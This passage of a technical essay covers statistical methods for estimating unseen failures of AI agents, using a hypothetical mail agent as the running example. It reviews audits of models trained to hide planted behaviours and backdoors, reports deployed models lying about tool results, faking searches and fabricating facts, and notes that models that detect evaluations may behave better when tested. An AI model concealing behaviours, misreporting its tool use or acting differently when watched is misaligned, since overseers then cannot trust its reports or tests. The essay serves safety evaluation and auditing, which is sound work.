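The procedure makes the rate too low because the researchers drop a case as soon as the judge calls it safe, and with twelve rules every case has twelve chances to be dropped. A case that fails in 90 per cent of runs, regardless of the rules, fails all twelve only 28 per cent of the time. Chance may also partly explain why the rate varied, with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 percentage points, when they reordered the rules.

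For these reasons, the individual uncovered cases are more useful than the uncovered rate. In one case, a user asks the agent to reply to an invoice, and the agent replies to the right email but takes the payment link from a different one. A tester can add this case to her suite whatever the rate is.

SafeAudit would need changes before it could audit the mail agent's suite. Chen, Yan and colleagues leave long tasks to future work. Their rules would also interfere with testing for the main failure of interest, in which compaction drops the ban on deletion. If the audit puts "MUST NOT delete without approval" in the system prompt, and the product keeps the system prompt through every compaction, the failure won't occur and the audit will count it as covered.

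### Faults planted in programs

Software engineers often measure what a test suite misses by planting known faults in a program. In fault seeding, a person inserts the faults, and the tester calculates the share that the tests find. Mutation testing automates this with a tool that makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Engineers call these copies mutants. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

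If line 6 of the ten-line deletion program is corrected so that it archives old messages, tests A, C and D cover every branch, and all three pass. The tool might then make three mutants. One reverses the condition in line 3, one reverses the condition in line 7, and one changes line 6 back to "delete". Test D kills the first two because they delete a recent message that the user hasn't approved. None of the three tests kills the third, which has the original mistake, so the score is two out of three. This shows the tester that, despite full branch coverage, she still needs something like test B, which uses an old message without approval.

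The mutation score is informative only if mutants resemble real faults, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites an early comparison in which mutants and real faults produced similar errors, and a later one which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may overrepresent simple mistakes in arithmetic or logic. There is even less evidence for neural networks. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), no earlier work had systematically examined how well their mutants represent real faults, and one team could reproduce only 52 per cent of the faults in curated collections.

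### Behaviours planted in language models

The nearest counterpart for a language model is a copy that researchers have trained to misbehave in a particular way. Auditors who don't know the behaviour then try to identify it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations or flattering the user. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

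With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which gives the model many varied texts to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat, the auditor found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest, so a tester who plants only easy faults will overestimate how well her audit works.

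The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports a similar figure, 56.2 per cent, but for the different task of recognising models fine-tuned for harm, and with false alarms held to 1 per cent. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

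Behaviours that appear only in narrow circumstances are much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician that appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations meeting its conditions. Five fixed questioning techniques never detected it when the auditors didn't know which politician it favoured. Once the auditors knew, each technique detected it in at most 17 per cent of attempts.

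Researchers should also check that a model actually shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. Seven passed by showing the behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but these were the clearest cases, so the result isn't comparable with AuditBench's averages.

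Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases and scored the auditor's descriptions from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on biases about race and worst on those about age. For some biases, its tools revealed more in models that had kept more of their original abilities, while for others they revealed less.

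None of AuditBench's behaviours depends on the number of tokens in the input. The closest is a model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) and *Telling FIBS* (2026), the triggers include rare words, the topic, the language of the question and the kind of user. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a behaviour that depends on the number of turns rather than on total length. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues planted behaviours triggered by length alone, but at tens to hundreds of tokens. They suggest that defenders compare similar inputs of controlled lengths. None of these studies includes a behaviour that begins at 500,000 tokens, which would be a far harder test.

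### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, capture-recapture, also works with two teams of testers. Say one team finds 30 kinds of failure in the mail agent, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it has found 40 per cent of all kinds, its 20 are 40 per cent of 50:

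N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the teams have seen 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 kinds, so an estimated 12 remain unseen. (It is a coincidence that 12 kinds are also on both lists.) The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough. A corrected formula by Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses for a similar problem, gives

(31 × 21) / 13 − 1 ≈ 49,

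with a standard error of about 6. The true total could easily be 38, with nothing left to find, or 60. The estimate also gives no discovery probability, since the unseen kinds may be common or extremely rare in use.

The calculation assumes that a failure found by one team is no easier than average for the other team to find, but usually it is easier. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, 20 easy and 80 hard. The first team finds 90 per cent of the easy kinds and 15 per cent of the hard ones, which is 18 + 12 = 30. The second finds 60 per cent and 10 per cent, which is 12 + 8 = 20. Even if the teams work independently, they can expect to have 10.8 easy kinds and 1.2 hard ones in common, or 12 in all. The lists and their overlap are the same size as before, so the estimate is still 50, but 62 kinds remain unseen instead of 12.

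Failures that neither team can find don't affect the estimate. If both teams test only inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, the formula would give 50 whether there are five or five hundred kinds of failure beyond that length.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides data for checking the formula, because the number of faults was known. Of 140 data items with planted faults, a rule-based program flagged 92 and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45 of the same items. The formula estimates the total as 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which implies 21 unseen faults when there were 28. The estimate is fairly close, probably because a program and a language model make different mistakes. In Dong's tests on ordinary code, by contrast, three families of language-model auditors all missed the same 57 of 110 defective programs, however often they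 read them.

Two teams that both use language models to write and grade sessions may share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Teams would do better to use different generators and different kinds of oracle.

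The teams shouldn't divide the work between them, though. If one tests short sessions and the other long ones, they might find only three kinds of failure in common, and the estimate would rise from 50 to 200. If they disagree about what counts as the same kind of failure and so miss two of their 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60. More teams would help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. With several teams, testers can also use the versions of the method described in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which allow for some faults being harder to find than others.

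### A proposal: failures planted at chosen lengths

The mail agent's tester could ask a colleague to plant failures at input lengths that the colleague chooses and keeps secret. None of the studies above has tried this proposal.

The colleague can start by changing the ordinary code around the agent, without retraining a model, so that the code sends an unapproved deletion when a session meets a condition, such as being longer than 480,000 tokens and having a failed search after the last compaction. He plants ten such failures in each of the seven length bands from the earlier experiment. One version of the agent can carry all 70, because the code can record which one caused each deletion. The tester then runs her 300 sessions per band on this version and on an unaltered one, without knowing which is which. Reading the inputs once costs about $3,400 for each version.

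She can partly calculate the result in advance. As in the earlier experiment, 300 sessions are very likely to include a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of a band's sessions, but have only a 26 per cent chance of including one that occurs in 0.1 per cent. The audit is worth running because the actual result may differ from the calculated one. Suppose she expects to find nine or ten of the failures in the longest band and finds five. If the code recorded the deletions she didn't find, her oracle missed them. If it didn't record them, her generator isn't producing the sessions she thinks it is. To check only the oracle, the colleague can insert unapproved deletions into the logs of finished sessions, which requires no model runs.

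Planting ten failures in each band is enough to reveal a serious gap in the suite, but not to rule one out. If the suite catches all ten, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it catches more than 74 per cent of failures of the kind planted in that band. If it catches 30 out of 30, we can be equally confident that it catches more than 90 per cent.

Failures caused by the surrounding code may be easier to notice than failures by a model that has lost track of its instructions. A second stage could therefore use an open-weight model trained to break the rule only in long sessions. Before the audit, the colleague would have to confirm that the model breaks the rule at the chosen lengths, obeys it at others, and can still do ordinary work at 900,000 tokens. Otherwise the tester might find failures that nobody planted and count them as successes.

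The colleague also needs to choose conditions that the tester hasn't thought of. If he takes them all from her list of factors, her suite will do well, and the audit will miss the same problems the suite misses. For example, he could tie some failures to calendar invitations, which aren't on her list. Her suite can then find those failures only if some of her mailboxes happen to contain invitations.

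## Statistical estimates of failures not yet seen

The mail agent's tester may not have the budget for planted failures or a second team, but the results of a single suite hold some evidence about what it missed. If nearly every kind of behaviour in her sessions has occurred many times, the next session will probably show nothing new. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably others just as rare that haven't occurred yet.

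### Counting the behaviours seen once

Suppose she runs 1,000 sessions and sorts them into classes by what the agent did, such as "asked for approval and waited" or "archived old mail without asking". Twelve of the classes contain exactly one session. The discovery probability is the chance that the next session falls into a class she has not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of classes seen once by the number of sessions:

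12 / 1,000 = 1.2 per cent.

The estimate works by treating a session picked at random from the 1,000 as if it came next after the other 999. This is valid if the sessions are independent draws from one distribution, because their order then makes no difference. The picked session is new if none of the other 999 shares its class, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 sessions.

The algebra gives the same answer. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of classes seen exactly once in n sessions is Σ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves

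Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1),

which is the chance that a session belongs to a class that n − 1 earlier sessions missed. She has run n sessions rather than n − 1, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, work out the difference exactly. If eight classes occurred twice, the main correction is 8 divided by the 499,500 pairs of sessions, or less than 0.002 percentage points.

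Chance matters far more. With f₁ classes seen once and f₂ seen twice, the standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, here 0.5 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 0.5 or 2 per cent. Lee and Böhme used a program to search for better estimators. Those it found had a mean squared error roughly 80 per cent of Good-Turing's, so their typical error was only about a tenth smaller.

### From species to program paths

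Ecologists use the estimate to judge how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing the same way, with each generated input as a caught animal and each class of program behaviour as a species. In the paper's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image library, and the classes were the paths that inputs took through the program.

After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The probability that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about seven in a million, and Böhme could expect a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. AFL's display shows the time since the last new path. This was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, so an engineer relying on the display would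 have thought discoveries were speeding up.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how many classes remain unseen, f₁² / (2f₂). At 12 hours, 447 paths had occurred once and 70 twice, so the estimate was 447² / 140, or about 1,430 paths beyond the 4,944 already found. For the mail agent, the estimate is 12² / 16 = 9 classes. These estimates tend to be too low because classes much rarer than those seen once or twice barely affect the counts.

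Böhme also classifies runs by whether the program crashed, so a first crash always belongs to a new class and can't be more likely than a new class. The same holds for the mail agent's first failure if no class contains both failing and passing sessions, which requires an oracle that detects every failure. This bound is loose because most new classes are harmless. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the zero-failure bound already limits the failure rate to 0.3 per cent, a quarter of the estimated discovery probability. The discovery probability is more useful as a sign that the agent is still doing new things, some of which the oracle may not have been written to check.

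The simple formula fails when a session shows several behaviours, as long sessions usually do, because it then estimates the expected number of new classes in the next session, which can be greater than 1. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program in which four classes have each occurred only once after 99 runs. The hundredth run takes a rare, long path with about a thousand steps that no other run contains, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one class seen in no other run. There are three such runs in the example, so the estimate is 3 per cent. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the simple formula's. For the mail agent, a million-token session with forty behaviours seen in no other session would count once instead of forty times.

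### What the estimate depends on

Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The mail agent's grammar can't produce attachments, so the tester's 1.2 per cent doesn't cover them, however common they are in real mail. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), he also interprets the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, but only for an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's.

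Adaptive testing biases the estimate. Fuzzers such as AFL build on their earlier finds, so the chance of reaching a given error rises during the campaign, but the estimate still counts the early inputs, for which that chance was lower. In 2018 Böhme judged the bias to be reasonably small, although one of his forecasts had already been too low for this reason. Ten minutes into a run, he predicted that statement coverage would be 71.7 per cent five minutes later, but it was 83.3 per cent.

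Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. One of their corrections counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last saved an input. Another, which worked best, makes a separate estimate for each saved input and weights it by how often the fuzzer chooses that input.

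Searches such as STELLAR adapt in much the same way. The mail agent's tester can avoid the problem by using the search to find failures and a separate set of random sessions to make the estimate.

Her choice of classes matters at least as much. If she treats every transcript as its own class, all 1,000 sessions are unique and the estimate is 1,000 / 1,000 = 1, and it would still be 1 after a million sessions. Sorting by the exact order of tool calls hardly helps, since two sessions of a hundred steps rarely match. If she uses only the classes "pass" and "fail" and every session passes, no class has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is just as useless.

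A workable scheme for the mail agent might classify each run by whether the summary kept the rule, whether the agent asked for approval, and what it did with the mail. Merging classes can lower the true discovery probability but never raise it, so a tester could merge them to get a more reassuring number. Testers should therefore set the classes before the runs and publish them with the result.

### Forecasting the worst of a million queries

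All these formulas treat two passing sessions the same, even if the agent would fail one of them in 1 per cent of repeats and the other almost never. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set, then predict the highest p among many more queries from the same distribution.

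They first convert each probability into a score by taking logarithms twice:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score is above ψ. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

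−ln n = a Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The paper's final formula contains ln n − b, which seems to be a sign error for ln n + b. Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The line through these two points has a = −4.6 and b = −13.8. For n = 100, the formula with the plus sign correctly gives −2, while the printed one gives 4.

With the correct sign, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score:

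| Queries | Score of the worst | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% |

In 1,000 test queries, the worst one elicits the behaviour about once in 90 attempts. In a million queries, the worst one is forecast to elicit it in more than one attempt in three. The forecast is fairly sensitive to the data. If the worst probability in 1,000 queries were 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, with the same score at 100 queries, the forecast for a million would be 22 per cent. If it were 1.7 per cent, the forecast would be 51 per cent.

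The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. The method uses the Gumbel distribution because it has the required straight tail. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the straight line is an assumption that has to be tested in experiments. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* also applies the theory in software testing, to information leaks in Java libraries.

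### How good the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries on two Claude models and their untuned versions. Their main method fits a line to the top ten test queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

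| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by a factor of more than a hundred on average. The error was smaller with larger test sets. With 1,000 queries, it averaged a factor of between 16 and 29, depending on how far ahead the forecast went. A developer who treated each forecast as a safe upper limit would have been wrong about one time in three.

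These figures describe how likely the models were to write one specified sentence about each substance. The researchers could calculate this from the models' token probabilities, without sampling answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In that test, the forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted whether the worst probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time. The method also worked fairly well for system prompts, tested with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

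Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but generating that many to check was too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt to what they learn. Forecasts based on replayed conversations use data that is closer to real use.

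For the mail agent, the main obstacle is the cost of measuring p. An agent can break its rule in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is of little use and the tester has to sample. If a session has a failure probability of 0.06 per cent, she would usually see no failures in 100 repeats and about six in 10,000. But repeating 1,000 sessions of a million tokens 10,000 times each would cost about $2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's price, even if the agent takes only one step each time. Nearly all of that would be for rereading cached text. She could save money by dropping sessions early if they are unlikely to be among the top ten, which Jones and colleagues suggest along with importance sampling.

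### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Importance sampling makes a rare event common, then corrects for having done so. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to harmful answers. They sample k answers to one fixed query from an unsafe copy of the model. If p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the copy, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

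(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Suppose the mail agent deletes without approval once in 10,000 attempts at a certain session, and the unsafe copy does so once in five. If each of these deletions is 2,000 times as likely under the copy, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 samples from the copy, the tester can expect 100 deletions, which give an estimate of (100 / 2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, the agent's true rate. With 500 samples from the original agent, she would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no deletions.

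To build the copy, Angell and colleagues record a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. If they add too much, the copy writes answers that the original would almost never write, and these get almost no weight. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the strength, the blend and the switching point by a search on a tenth of the queries.

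The estimate is unbiased if the copy can produce every answer that the original can. Blending guarantees this because the copy can still produce any token that the original can. The tester also needs the exact probability of each answer under both models and a judge that labels the answers correctly.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose half of the agent's unapproved deletions happen because it misreads a summary, and the copy is no more likely to misread one than the original. Then 500 samples will usually contain only deletions with other causes, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In rare cases, the samples will include a deletion caused by a misreading, and its very large weight will make the estimate too high. These overestimates bring the average up to the true value.

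Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 harmful queries, on five open models with up to about 14 billion weights. Importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

The ordinary samples also showed that testing one answer per query can miss many queries that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of queries, but when it gave 10,000 random answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them.

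The comparison is weakest for rare failures, where the method would help most. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, and Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any practical number of samples.

Rewording a query can change the estimate more than any of these errors. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the most harmful of 25 rewrites. Testers therefore need estimates for many queries, and Angell and colleagues used theirs to predict the worst case among new queries. They estimated the distribution of risk from 30 per cent of 7,725 rewrites and predicted the other 70 per cent well. But they split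 the rewrites at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence for predictions about new wordings than about new requests.

The method requires the model's weights, so, as with RACC, outside testers cannot use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and left conversations to future work.

### More queries are not longer queries

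None of these methods extrapolates from one input length to another. Good-Turing applies to the next session from the same generator, the straight-line forecast applies to more queries from the same distribution, and importance sampling applies to a single input. The queries in both language-model studies were also short.

A forecast can be far too low if the test sessions miss a rare kind of failure. Suppose the worst scores among ordinary sessions are −3 at 100 sessions and −2.8 at 1,000. The line then predicts a worst score of −2.2 at a million sessions, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.01 per cent. Suppose also that in one session out of 10,000, a compaction drops the deletion rule, and the agent then deletes without approval half the time. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test sessions include no such session. In that case, the ten highest scores would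 give no warning, yet a million sessions would include about a hundred in which the rule was dropped.

The tester can fit a separate line in each of her seven length bands. With 1,000 sessions per band and 100 answers per session, this would cost about $40,000, again assuming one step per answer. She could then forecast results for larger numbers of sessions at each length she tested. To forecast beyond 960,000 tokens, she would have to guess how the lines change with length, and the experiments on classifiers showed that such guesses can be badly wrong. She could test this extrapolation at little cost by predicting the longest band's results from the six shorter bands, which nobody seems to have tried.

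The weights in importance sampling depend only on the text that the model writes, so a history of 900,000 tokens written in advance does not make the estimates less accurate. A long series of actions can make them much less accurate, because the weight of a session is the product of the weights of its steps. If variation in the weights reduces the effective sample size by 9 per cent at every step, 10,000 sessions of a hundred steps are worth about one ordinary sample. The tester could use the unsafe copy only for the step at which the agent decides whether to delete. She would then get good estimates for failures that are rare at that step, but failures that depend on something unusual earlier, such as a bad summary, would still turn up only as often as that earlier event does.

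### What a residual-risk statement should contain

A discovery probability of 1.2 per cent or a forecast of 37 per cent means little without the conditions it depends on. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a "risk contract" for claims about agents. The contract states an upper limit, at a stated confidence, on the probability that a named system will break a stated requirement over a named distribution of runs. The system includes the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, and its environment. Each piece of evidence also comes with its assumptions and origin, so that readers don't count two results based on the same labels as independent.

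Huang applies this to 456 published runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If all 456 runs were independent, its failure rate would be below 0.66 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and treating only the tasks as independent raises the limit to 2.6 per cent. Neither limit measures the risk in actual use, because the published runs don't show how often each kind of task occurs there.

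The runs also show why a statement has to name the requirement and the oracle. In 30 of them, the agent violated the company's policy by restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The benchmark's own oracle passed 22 of these runs because it checked only the outcome.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) adds rules for stating the result. Residual risk must be reported as either an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never silently zero". The tester sets the highest acceptable rate before the test, and if the upper bound exceeds it, the claim stays unresolved. Every result has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Srivastava says nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, but these rules are sensible anyway. A forecast made with Jones and colleagues' method could be reported under these rules as an estimate, but not as an upper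 bound.

Neither paper lists input length as an item of its own. It would fit under Huang's distribution or Srivastava's operating conditions, but a tester of long-context systems would do better to state it separately. A statement for the mail agent could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | no deletion without the user's approval; moving mail to the trash counts, archiving doesn't |
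| System | model version, instructions and tools; compaction at 500,000 tokens |
| Distribution | sessions from the published generator, each with a new mailbox and a final request to tidy it |
| Lengths covered | seven bands from 7,500 to 960,000 tokens, 300 sessions in each |
| Oracle | a program that compares the log of deletions with the list of approvals |
| Highest acceptable rate | 2% in any band, set before the test |
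| Result and bound | no failures; below 1.6% in every band, with 95% confidence for all seven together |
| New behaviour | 25 classes seen once in 2,100 sessions: discovery probability 1.2% |
| Abstentions | sessions above 960,000 tokens; attachments; deliberate attacks |
| Expiry | six months, or earlier if a listed component changes |

The bound is 1.6 per cent rather than 1 because the seven bands share the permitted 5 per cent error. In return, the bound holds for any mix of lengths up to 960,000 tokens, so the tester doesn't have to know how long a particular user's sessions are. But she needs reason to think that real sessions of a given length fail no more often than generated ones. Otherwise, she should make no claim about the risk in use and report only the result for the generator.

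The list of components also limits how many tests she has to repeat. If the company moves the compaction threshold from 500,000 to 800,000 tokens, she can keep the results for the six shorter bands, because their sessions never reach either threshold. Only the band from 480,000 to 960,000 tokens needs new tests, and reading its 300 inputs once costs about $1,700.

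## What deployed systems have shown

The mail agent's residual-risk statement covers only sessions that the tester's program generated, and she can't rule out that real sessions fail more often. A company whose product already has users can make its tests more realistic by building them from past user sessions. OpenAI published a large study of this approach in June 2026.

### Replaying real conversations

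*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new, unreleased model write the next answer. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking check that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. The share of bad answers serves as a forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

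One analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and a program removed identifying details before the analysis.

Because the inputs come from real use, nobody has to guess the operational profile. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from real use or from an evaluation, it labelled 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4 per cent for real ones. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the mail agent's tester would benefit from running the same check on her generated mailboxes.

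### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases in which the rate of a misbehaviour could rise or fall. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent). Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

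The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had answered the challenging prompts unsafely, so the method using those prompts predicted no change. Excluding the extremism cases, the methods score nine and seven out of ten. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so she can't rely on the method only in the cases where it does best.

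OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
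| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative to deployment simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study provides no evidence that it forecasts better overall (p = 0.66). The score gives a larger penalty to forecasts that assigned a lower probability to the observed counts. Large misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the excellent forecast for lying about tools.

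In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, while the old rate would have been too low by a factor of three. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations. If their copy of the product was faithful, this should have reproduced the rates seen in use, but it did not for the worst categories. They estimate a faithful copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They suspect their software for sampling answers differed from the product's, and say they have since fixed this.

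Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 and revised them after it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two errors in the baseline figures, both of which had favoured their own method. In one, the old rate of fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7. To their credit, they corrected both errors and reported the history. Their rate forecasts were better than those based on challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but because of these changes, that result is not a confirmed prediction.

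Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated the system prompt during those weeks. Six months may be too long for a residual-risk statement to remain valid when a product changes this often.

### Failures nobody had listed

A separate program searches the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour outside the 20 categories. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only new kind the researchers know of in these deployments. When they later ran the search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour, so running it before the release would have revealed the problem. They call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

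The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. It covered about 700,000 conversations, so a behaviour that occurs more than once in 35,000 answers is very likely to appear at least ten times. The researchers assume that the search always finds behaviours that appear that often. OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

These limits make long sessions hard to assess even if the sample includes them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is longer than 500,000 tokens, and the model misbehaves in a new way in a tenth of those. The 700,000 conversations would include about 70 long ones, and about seven of those would contain the failure, too few to reach the threshold of ten. The overall failure rate would be one in 100,000, but users would see the failure in one out of ten long sessions.

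### How far this covers long inputs

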